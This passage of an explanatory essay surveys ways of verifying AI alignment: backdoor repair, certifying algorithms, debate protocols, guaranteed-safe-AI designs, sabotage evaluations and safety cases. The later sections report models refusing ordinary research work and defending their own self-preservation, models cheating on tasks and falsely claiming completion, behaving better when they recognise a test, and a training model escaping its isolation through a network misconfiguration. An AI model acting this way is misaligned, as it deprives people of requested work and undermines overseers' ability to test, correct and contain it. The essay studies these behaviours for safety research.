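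Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but this also requires a limit on the length of inputs. Consider a program that takes an even number above 2, tries every pair of smaller primes, and lies only if no pair adds up to the number. It halts on every input, but whether it ever lies depends on Goldbach's conjecture. If the length of inputs were limited, a checker could try them all, though perhaps not in any useful time. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but one computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to try that many.

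They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned. Their proposal shows that undecidability needn't prevent building a system with a guarantee, but it doesn't supply a judge or show that a highly capable system can be built from the permitted parts.

### Repairing a fault without finding it

In some cases a developer can remove a fault that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The model is right 90% of the time, but the seller has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden way to control its output. A customer who pays the seller might learn that writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street" makes the model pass a fraudulent return. Earlier work by Goldwasser and others showed that a seller can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that finding it would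 require breaking standard encryption.

The defence grew out of a method from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers that wrap around at n, as hours do on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this about a hundred times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will be wrong at most about 1% of the time, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

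Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this idea to models whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function. Suppose the correct rule is 2x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model output 100 at x = 0. The defender queries the model at x = 3 and x = 5 and gets 7 and 11. The line through these two results gives the correct value, 1, at x = 0. When there are many input variables, the defender chooses random points on a line through the point of interest, repeats the process and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, but small errors in the model's outputs can grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

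Under this guarantee, a repair is secure if the repaired model is essentially the same as one drawn from a distribution of clean models, whether or not the seller planted a backdoor. The defender specifies this distribution beforehand without using the suspect model, for example by choosing the distribution that honest training would produce. In the strongest version, the distribution of repaired models is almost identical to that of clean models. In the linear case, each prediction is very likely to be within a set distance of the clean model's prediction, but an attacker can still influence where it falls within that distance.

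The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test on random examples. Security also depends on the assumption that the true answers are close to a function of a suitable kind, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such repair can work without some assumption about the data.

The tax authority can thus have good grounds for trusting the repaired model without learning whether the original had a backdoor. But it still relies on verification, because somebody had to prove that the repair works and somebody has to justify the assumption about the data. For the honest assistant, nobody has a comparable way to replace a question about a drug's safety with random questions whose answers determine the correct answer. The clean models also have to be trustworthy. If honest training tends to produce assistants that lie, removing everything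 the seller planted would still leave an assistant that lies.

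## Systems and outputs that come with a proof

The repaired tax model comes with a general guarantee but no evidence about any single return. Other designs meet the forum participant's request more literally by delivering a proof with each answer or with the program itself.

### Programs that justify their answers

Most programs give an answer and leave the user to trust it. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a certificate, and a separate checker confirms that the certificate proves the answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, illustrate this with a program that takes a set of dots joined by lines and decides whether two colours are enough if every line must join dots of different colours. When all the dots are connected, the program works like this:

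1. Colour any dot red.
2. Give each uncoloured neighbour of a coloured dot the opposite colour, and record which dot it got its colour from. Repeat until every dot has a colour.
3. If every line joins two different colours, return the colouring.
4. If a line joins two dots of the same colour, trace both dots back to where their colours came from, and return the loop that this makes.

Suppose lines join five dots, A to E, in a ring. The program colours A red, then B and E green, then C and D red. C and D are neighbours with the same colour, so the program traces C back through B to A, and D back through E to A, and returns the whole ring. Two colours would have to alternate around the ring, but it has an odd number of lines, so the starting dot would need both colours. The ring therefore proves that two colours are not enough. Both "yes" and "no" answers always have a short proof when there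 are two colours, but nobody knows whether every "no" has one when there are three.

The user only has to understand why an odd ring rules out a colouring with two colours, not how the program works or why there is always an odd ring when two colours fail. If the program is free of bugs, its users will never have a reason to doubt it, even though, as McConnell and colleagues point out, perhaps nobody, including its programmer, knows for certain that it is correct. People can therefore verify every answer they use without verifying the program.

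Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, came to favour this approach after a bug was found in their own software library. The bug was in a program that tested whether a network can be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing, and it went undetected through about two years of intensive use. The paper counts more than 100 certifying algorithms and proves that any deterministic program can be turned into one, in a weak sense, while slowing it by at most a constant factor. But the conversion needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which the owner of an untrusted program doesn't have.

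A single certificate can also cover every run of a program. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, a program comes with a formal proof that it satisfies a stated specification. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program or whether somebody altered it on the way. An altered program runs only if the proof still shows that it satisfies the specification. Early uses were modest, such as proving type safety, which rules out errors like treating a piece of text as a number. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that machine learning now makes far more ambitious uses feasible, because it can find proofs too complex for people to produce.

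Nobody can yet prove that all of a large neural network's answers are correct, but a network might learn to prove its answers one at a time. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed *self-proving models* in 2024. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes these models as demonstrating to a fixed, hand-written verifier that their outputs are correct. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier questions the model about each answer while the model is in use.

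Suppose, for example, that a network outputs 18 as the largest number that divides both 252 and 198, along with the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier confirms that 18 divides both and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side of that equation, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18.

A sound verifier rejects every wrong answer, whatever went wrong in the network's training and whatever the network is trying to do. (If its questions are random, there is a small chance of error.) Training affects only how often the network finds an answer it can prove. This would be ideal for work from an AI that people don't trust, but writing the verifier requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which nobody has for "good medical advice".

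### Debate before a weak judge

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier questions a more powerful prover. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even one that takes exponentially long, by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this result fails in general once the computation can consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing how. Questions about alignment depend on human judgement, which is a black box in this sense.

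A second prover can make up for the loss. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI writes a large change to a company's software and another looks for flaws. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which relies on a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now has to check only the version number, not the rest of the code.

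Irving and his co-authors showed that debate between perfect players lets a fast judge decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory limited by a power of the input's length. Their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest debater might have to simulate another AI for exponentially many steps, which no real system can do.

*Doubly-efficient debate* removes that requirement. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, debater A claims that a long computation ends in "yes" and states the computation's state at the halfway point. Debater B says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 20 rounds, they have narrowed a million steps down to one, which the judge checks.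 In another version, A writes out every step and B points to one of them.

People don't always agree, so another theorem treats each human judgement as a probability. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If debater B objects, human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

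This theorem applies only if small errors have a limited effect on the final result. If every such probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by at most Kε, for some fixed number K. An honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority verdict of about 100 independent debates reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to roughly 2%.

The number of human judgements depends on K and not on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large, and the theorem doesn't show that people could make that many in practice. The protocol as printed draws 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K, so with K = 1 it would require nearly 20 million judgements about a single disputed step. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than necessary, and the Lean version of the theorem uses different ones.

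Debaters can also propose their own solution, which is closer to what the plan in the LessWrong thread needs. The guarantee then covers only solutions with a complete written argument that people could in principle check step by step. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and the paper leaves open what happens when those judgements are wrong on some questions. If an alignment method depends on a concept that no human judge has, these theorems don't help.

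### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work, but leaving parts out can help dishonest debaters. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and debater A claims that x is prime. A divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Debater B can run a fast test that shows x isn't prime, so B knows that one of the ten claims is false. To say which one, B would have to find a factor of x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Researchers call an argument like A's an *obfuscated argument*. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose naturally in experiments on debate.

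*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* splits the question into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a human to judge. The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the probabilities.

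In the example with the ten ranges, the estimator can assign each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, and the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that claim into ten more, the next error is about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from its obfuscation.

The estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover, by giving low probabilities to many true claims. The theorem therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument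 with ten steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 10, because the steps' probabilities of error add up if no two steps are ever wrong together. The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question itself. Neither condition is necessary for safety, because the estimator can still beat false arguments on average, with somewhat more computing than the prover uses.

Two features of the theorem limit its use for alignment. First, the points guaranteed to an honest prover shrink quickly as the argument gets deeper, to 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4096 of a point. Second, the protection against dishonesty is an average over many questions. If a prover answers 999 questions in 1,000 truthfully and lies about the one that matters, the part of the limit on its average payoff that depends on being right falls by only a thousandth.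 The AI in the earlier example, which sabotages only its most important piece of work, is such a prover, and its good average behaviour doesn't certify that piece. The theorems about doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, hold for each question separately.

A July 2026 revision of the paper reports that an earlier preprint had a mistake in its main theorem. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and three of the authors found and repaired the problem. Researchers who want proofs of alignment will also have to trust theorems about proof protocols. That is a good reason to check those theorems by machine, as Irving and his co-authors did with the 2023 theorem about varying human judgements. Other researchers have returned to a single prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), supported by the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, applies doubly-efficient interactive proofs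 to AI safety.

### Proofs for whole AI systems

Debate checks an AI's answers, but AI agents also take actions. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want the machines that would carry out those actions to require proofs. Powerful chips would run only code that comes with a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would take no action without a proof that it meets their rules. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker, which can be very short. One for the Metamath proof language is 300 lines long.

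Tegmark and Omohundro call systems with safety proofs the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how. Every safety property that holds for a finite machine does have a proof, because a checker could in principle go through every state. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write, as the hardness results suggest, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. The argument also covers only the computer, not the people and objects around it.

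*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's. Each design has three parts, and the paper ranks the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | What it supplies | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings | Assumptions hidden in the training data | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
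| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | None | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | A guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee can be a proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation. For a self-driving car, the specification would contain driving rules, and the world model would describe the vehicle, other road users and the weather. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks the actions it proposes. This applies the idea of a certifying algorithm to actions, but the verifier checks for safety instead of correctness, and whether an action is safe depends on the world.

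Leike's once-and-for-all solution also ends in a proof, but it has no separate world model. His formal theory of alignment would have to handle people who contradict themselves, several people and AI systems at once, and tasks that the user can't understand. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, he expects either this theory or the final proof to be the hardest part, and is much less sure how hard the theory is than how hard the proof is. The other path he describes is for alignment research just to stay ahead of each new generation of AI, and he expected his field to do that until it found a lasting solution.

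By 2026, AI had made the most visible progress on finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that one AI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020 and another proved 82.6% in 2022. They expected AI to do the same for software soon. Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis goes far beyond those results and supports their optimism about proof search. It supports their optimism about verified software somewhat less directly, because there the AI has to write a useful program as well as a proof. But Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain responsible for specifications, with help from AI, and faster provers do little to reduce that work.

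### A valid proof of the wrong property

Much depends on the specification. Suppose, for example, that a hospital asks an AI for software to run a pump that delivers pain medication after surgery. In the world model, each patient has an untreated pain score s between 0 and 10, and each unit of the drug lowers the score by 1 until it reaches 0. A dose of d units therefore results in a score of max(0, s − d). The specification requires that the score never exceed 3.

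The AI returns a program that always gives 10 units, along with a proof. Since s is at most 10, s − 10 is at most 0, so the score is 0, which doesn't exceed 3. The proof is valid, and any proof assistant would accept it.

If more than 8 units stops a patient's breathing, the certified pump would kill everyone connected to it. The model's prediction would still be correct, since none of them would be in pain. A sensible program would give s − 3 units to patients with a score above 3 and nothing to the rest. It meets the same specification and never gives more than 7 units, but the certificate doesn't distinguish it from the deadly program. An AI that looks for the program with the simplest proof might well choose the deadly one.

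The definition of guaranteed safe AI doesn't automatically exclude this case, because it only requires the world model to cover effects relevant to the specification, and this specification mentions only pain. The hospital can add a condition that the dose must never exceed 8 units, which rules out the deadly program and allows the sensible one. But somebody has to think of that condition and every other one that matters.

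Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem under the name Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A low pain score is usually a sign of good care, but it stops being one when a powerful search looks for any way at all to lower it. They accept that a specification may therefore have to be very accurate, and that something as vague as "harm" is hard to define formally, though they note that theoretical proposals exist. They have several replies:

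- Many valuable properties are easy to specify. Nobody should be able to log in to a computer without valid credentials, for example, and a DNA synthesiser should never make certain pathogens.
- A specification can be stricter than necessary. It might forbid an AI any incentive to influence the outside world, which gives up some safe systems in order to exclude unsafe ones.
- Engineers can sometimes specify a whole system more easily than its parts. Nobody can define exactly what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to state.
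- AI systems could criticise specifications and look for cases in which two candidates disagree.

These replies make a good case for proving narrow properties, which would be worth doing even if nobody ever specified alignment. But they don't show how to turn narrow proofs into a proof that a system reliably does what people intend. AI critics are more promising for the pump, because one could flag the effect of 10 units on breathing, and people would recognise the problem at once. Critics would help less with a flaw that people couldn't recognise even after an AI had described it.

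Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise what they want at some stage, so the difficulty isn't special to theirs. That is a fair defence of their research programme, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a certified system is aligned. Leike expected this difficulty to remain even in his full solution, because the values that people supply would be fuzzy. The proof would have to use a learned specification, perhaps another neural network, with faults of its own.

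### When the model of the world is wrong

Even the corrected pump is safe only if 8 units is a safe limit for every patient. Someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly might stop breathing at 5 units, and the sensible program would still give that patient 7 if their pain score was 10. The proof would still be valid, just as Fetzer's program could be flawless and still go wrong on a faulty chip, but a patient is much harder to describe than a chip.

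One reply is to include uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. The guarantee then accounts for errors in the model, but the model has to be very accurate for the guarantee to stay high over many steps. With an error probability of one in 1,000 per step, the guarantee falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% over the same 1,000 steps requires an error probability of about one in 100,000. A proof also can't supply the value of ε, so someone has to justify it separately.

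The model can instead allow a range of possibilities and require the proof to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, because an accurate and understandable model of people would amount to artificial general intelligence. In the pump example, suppose the model allows the highest safe dose to be any amount from 4 units upwards. A safe pump can then never give more than 4 units, which leaves a patient with a pain score of 10 at 6. No program can meet the limits on both pain and risk, so the hospital has to accept more pain or learn more about its patients.

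Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can inspect. The AI might also need to understand only one weakness in its surroundings to be dangerous, while the model used in the proof has to cover all of them.

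Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Such models have worked well in bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models, but bridge builders also learned from collapses, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for mistakes in its designers' assumptions.

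Stating the assumptions also lets a machine check them while it is running. The design for a self-driving car includes monitors that watch for conditions outside the world model and hand control to a backup system, which has to follow only a smaller core of safety rules. The pump could similarly measure the patient's breathing and stop the drug when breathing slows. A failure of the model then does less harm, provided the monitor reacts in time and stopping is itself safe.

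### Proofs about trained networks

Some trained parts of a language model can be proved correct. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports on small trained blocks, used with three language models, that answer yes-or-no questions about people linked by chains of statements. All 23 training runs that learned the task produced a block that the researchers could prove correct for inputs of every size, under certain conditions, such as the chains never looping back on themselves. The proof assistant Lean checked nine of the proofs.

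The researchers also applied their method to five runs that hadn't learned the task, and it rejected all of them. One of the five passed all 3,000 random tests, but the tests let the block run for as long as it needed, so they couldn't reveal that it was too slow. At the point where the language model would read its answer, the block was still wrong on chains of four or more statements. The gap between model and world also appears on a small scale inside the AI, because the proofs cover only the block. They take its inputs as given, so the researchers still have to measure how well the language model turns text into those inputs.

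Leike noted in 2022 that a theorem about a whole language model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take at least 175 gigabytes just to state and would have to cover about 10^10,000 possible inputs. The best methods at the time could prove only that small image classifiers resist tiny changes to a picture. He suspected that in practice someone would first have to understand what every neuron does and then use that knowledge to write a much shorter proof.

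Tegmark and Omohundro accept that neural networks are too messy to verify easily, and expect that most of the systems people finally deploy will not be networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then convert what the network had learned into ordinary code with a proof. They see no reason why the code should perform worse, since networks' advantage comes from how well they learn, not how they run. This is plausible for a task with a compact method, such as sorting a list, but much less clear for conversation or medical advice, where a model's ability may depend on billions of small facts and habits that have no shorter description.

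Tegmark and Omohundro raise another difficulty themselves. An AI that could turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an artificial general intelligence, in which case developers would have to build the unsafe version before they could get the safe one. The two propose having a separate AI study the first one's network and write the code instead. Nobody would have to trust the separate AI's results, because a checker would examine the code, but developers would still have to run that AI before they had any proof about it.

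Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting that risk by training the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, and allowing it only to add to a library of formal statements. Such an AI could prove theorems about the pump's software, but its training would include nothing about patients, so the world model would have to come from somewhere else.

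## Verification by evidence when no proof is available

Nobody has a proof that any widely used language model is aligned, and existing proofs cover only small trained blocks or narrow properties. Developers therefore rely on weaker evidence. They test how a model behaves, study how they trained it, read its reasoning, and decide how much confidence this evidence justifies.

### Testing the product and trusting its maker

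Some of this evidence concerns what an AI produces, and some concerns how it came to produce it. Carlsmith calls checking the first output-focused verification and checking the second process-focused verification. His main example, in the notes version of *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, is a new solar cell. A buyer who measures how much electricity the cell makes from sunlight is checking the output. A buyer is relying on the process if they trust the cell because the company's earlier cells worked, because they studied the design and concluded from known principles that it should work, or because the company would face ruinous lawsuits if it lied.

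An independent auditor's report counts as a check on a solar company's output, but a report from an auditor the company funds and staffs does not, because it is only as trustworthy as the company. The same problem arises when AI systems check each other, since two copies of one model are rather like a company and its in-house auditor.

Most checks on an output also depend on some belief about the process that produced it. The closest Carlsmith comes to an exception is factoring a semiprime, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, no matter who supplied them. By contrast, a superintelligence that wanted to deceive a buyer might build a solar cell that passes all the usual tests and still doesn't work. Buyers can ignore this possibility only because they know an ordinary company made the cell.

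For the worst failures, people can't check the output at all, since they can't wait to see whether an AI takes over before deciding whether to trust it. Carlsmith lists several process-focused alternatives:

- People can study how good performance generalises. If an AI trained on easy physics problems also solves medium ones, which people can still check, it may do well on hard ones that nobody can check.
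- They can train the AI to imitate humans and argue that it will go on behaving like one where nobody can check.
- They can look for its motives, for instance in its written reasoning, and trust its work because it is clearly trying to do the task as they meant it.
- They can list the main things that might go wrong, such as manipulation or collusion with other AIs, and gather evidence against each.

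The arguments from generalisation and imitation fail if the AI can tell which tasks people can check and behaves differently on the others. Reading its reasoning helps only if the reasoning reflects what causes its behaviour. A list of possible problems may leave out the one that matters.

### When a finite test is enough

Under some conditions a short test can settle whether a system is aligned. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a kind of driving test that a person could give to any robot. They assume that the person's values take the form of a reward function, which gives every situation a score. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward that any behaviour could be expected to earn from situation s, and let V(s) be the total expected from the robot's behaviour. The robot is aligned to within ε if

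V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s.

With ε = 0 the robot is exactly aligned, because it always does as well by the person's standards as anything could.

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes through a building. The short one takes 2 minutes and breaks a vase, and the long one takes 6 minutes and breaks nothing. The owner counts each minute as −1 and each broken vase as −10, so the long route is better (−6 versus −12). In a second building, the short route is the same but the long one takes 20 minutes, so the short route is better (−12 versus −20).

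The robot has its own weights, −a for a minute and −b for a vase, and the owner asks which route it prefers in each building. If it prefers the long route in the first, then 6a is less than 2a + b, so b is more than 4a. If it prefers the short route in the second, then 2a + b is less than 20a, so b is less than 18a. Any robot with weights in this range will always choose correctly in both buildings, so these two answers are enough to verify its behaviour there.

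Passing the test doesn't verify the robot's behaviour everywhere. In a third building, where the long route takes 9 minutes, the owner would still rather save the vase. A robot with b = 5a passes the test but breaks the vase here, because its penalty is 7a for the short route and 9a for the long one. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can design the test environments may be able to detect such failures. By observing the robot's policy in two carefully constructed environments, the tester can verify alignment across an infinite family of others.

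The proofs need assumptions that large language models don't clearly satisfy. The robot has to choose whatever scores best on some fixed reward function, which lets the tester predict its behaviour in new situations from a few answers. Nobody has shown that a language model's behaviour follows a single reward function. The robot's rewards must also depend on the same features as the owner's, such as minutes and vases. These features can be very complicated, but the tester has to know them, and nobody has a list of the features that make medical advice good.

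The tester also needs truthful answers. A robot that didn't care about vases but wanted to pass could claim to prefer the long route in the first building. Watching the robot instead of asking it doesn't fully solve this. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who sees only the robot's actions cannot verify exact alignment. A robot that sometimes chooses at random might happen to take the right route whenever somebody is watching.

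### A test for sabotage

Researchers testing current models can't rely on those assumptions, so they collect examples of behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It examines whether AI research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, which bears directly on the plan to let an AI solve alignment. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

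The tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which another AI model simulates the user's messages and the software tools' replies for the model under test. This evaluator can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. The team found that Petri's simulations were often unrealistic, so they gave the tested models a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

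Each scenario specified a purpose for the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves or better at mathematics, and an activity, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor. It also specified whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the tested model worked alone or with a user. A model whose values conflicted with the purpose could deliberately do the work badly, so that the research changed the other model less or moved it closer to the saboteur's values.

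An AI grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. People reviewed some of these and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms, mostly cases where the model had given sensible reasons for an imperfect choice. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. They objected, for example, that some self-preservation was worth keeping, or that humans should approve any training that affected the model itself. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format text for the study, on the grounds that the research involved deception. Refusals like this slow the research, but the researchers at least know the work hasn't been done.

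The absence of sabotage is some evidence that these models would not sabotage such research. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage it only when very confident that nobody will notice, or when triggered by something the scenarios didn't include. They also tested only this one route to harm, and they could not read GPT-5's full reasoning.

Some failures are also too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch. The researcher Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, worries about problems that never appear in testing but are common enough to occur in use. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no sabotage. A model that sabotages 0.3% of its tasks would still produce that result about 5% of the time. Over a million tasks, it would sabotage about 3,000.

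### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise. Souly and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might detect a test. The surroundings may look fake, or the task may be so unusual that a test is the most likely explanation.

To test how realistic the simulated surroundings were, researchers took real programming sessions by AISI staff and had models do the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed models one session of each kind and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the surroundings were fairly convincing. The models were much better at picking out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were higher than in ordinary programming work. Better simulation can't easily remove that clue, but it would matter less if models met equally unusual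 tasks in real use, because they would then be suspicious there too.

The team also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5. When asked directly, however, the early Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the sabotage tests. A model can therefore mention tests less often and still be at least as good at recognising them.

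Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and OpenAI reported a related difficulty in September 2025. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model's reasoning more often included statements that it was being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning to include more or fewer of these statements, the rate of covert actions changed. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests.

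Tests still catch misbehaviour. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from the developers' own reports on models released in 2026. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission (interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

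Other failures appeared only in use. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained to work on a task for a long time, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and then restored limited access. This verification by trial and error worked because the failures were recoverable.

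### Safety cases

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The argument is meant to show why test results should make anyone confident in the system, which a list of the results doesn't do. Operators of aircraft and nuclear power stations already use safety cases.

The argument that a weak AI system is safe can be simple. When AISI described its plans for safety cases in 2024, it noted that existing models lacked the abilities needed for severe harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. Capability tests were enough to support that argument, without knowledge of the models' goals. A more capable model needs a different argument, and *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* presents an early sketch of one. The sketch is meant to show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe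 by scheming, but the paper states that the sketch lacks crucial details. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases and reports that none of it has gone through formal peer review.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

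The proposal followed an incident on 20 September. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of OpenAI's network and gained limited internet access, and the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

A safety case for continuing such a run might include the claims that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it tries, and that staff can stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. Failed attempts to break out of the isolated environment could support the first, though the incident shows that a gap can go undetected until a model finds it. For the third, OpenAI could cite a control system that, as IT之家 reports, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

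None of these claims is that the model is aligned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases but can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training, the company depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. Alignment becomes more important once models have wider access, for instance to employees' computers. A safety case can therefore give good grounds for continuing to train a model that may be misaligned, but it doesn't provide the verification that the forum participant counted as part of solving alignment.

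The September guidelines do include some evidence about alignment. Developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders should also not see a model's reasoning. If training punished a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway, and people would lose a source of evidence about its motives.

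That source of evidence may already be weakening. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. For this reason, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want the rules for crossing a first capability limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

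One objection to safety cases is that the people who write them may look for evidence of safety and overlook the rest. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by giving several senior managers a veto over each training run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. But those managers still work for the company that wants the model, and Carlsmith's point about auditors applies to them. Outside reviewers would provide more independent evidence.

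### When AI researchers assess the next AI

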